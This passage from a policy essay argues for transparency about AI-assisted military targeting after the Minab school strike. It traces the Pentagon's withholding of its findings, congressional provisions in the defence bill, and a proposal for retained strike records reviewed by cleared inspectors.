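For Minab, the most useful records would be the date of the image on the screen and the history of any warning about old intelligence. For Barisha, they would be the detection and whatever happened between it and the order to attack. Reports suggest that Maven keeps much of this information. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify a target covers every stage of the process, including those where software helps. Investigators should therefore be able to examine every stage too.

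### Making the military publish

The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. The findings reached Central Command in April, and another official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. But in October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some staff the report would stay unpublished until after the elections at the earliest. It was still unpublished on 26 November, after the elections, according to Newsweek.

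In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon asking whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while its inquiry continued. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that in July, senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week.

Both chambers have also put demands into their versions of the annual defence bill. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft seeks the release of the Minab report and other investigations into civilian harm. By mid-June senators had also added a provision to restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon hands over certain information, including its findings on Minab, according to *Senate eyes Hegseth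 travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026). In October negotiators were still working on a final text.

The House provision is weak because its 30 days begin when the report is complete, and the Pentagon decides when that is. Officials have for months described the inquiry as nearly complete, while the department calls it ongoing. The provision would also send the report to the committee, not to the public or the families in Minab. The Senate's threat to the travel budget is cruder, but it at least gives the defence secretary a reason to finish the inquiry.

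Outside Congress, the UN human rights chief and several UN experts have called for an independent investigation. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the United States to publish its findings and to discipline or prosecute those responsible. The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap* argues that victims' families and international investigators have no legal way to force the release of the targeting data, the AI's recommendations or the chain of approval. This slightly overstates the problem, since the *New York Times* obtained parts of the Kabul investigation by suing under the US Freedom of Information Act. But the Act exempts properly classified material, which probably includes most of what an investigator would want.

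The military has some good reasons for secrecy. Images reveal how much its sensors can detect, and intercepted calls reveal whom it listens to. An enemy who knew a model's threshold and typical mistakes could disguise his trucks accordingly, much as people in Zaporizhzhia have disguised their propane tanks. Staff may also speak more frankly to an investigator if they know their words will stay private.

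These reasons apply much better to some facts than to others. The current threshold of a detector in daily use should stay secret. But Iran would probably gain little from learning how old an American picture of its school was, or how long someone looked at it. The military could release these details and black out the rest, as it did with the Kabul documents.

A law that forces the release of one report also does nothing for the next person in Barakat's position, who may not know that software was involved. Congress could require the military to keep the records in the table for every strike that software helped to select, and to let an inspector with the right clearance read them whenever someone makes a credible claim of civilian harm. The inspector would tell the claimant whether software flagged the target, whether a person checked it against other evidence and whether the military accepts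 that it made a mistake, none of which would help an enemy hide a truck.
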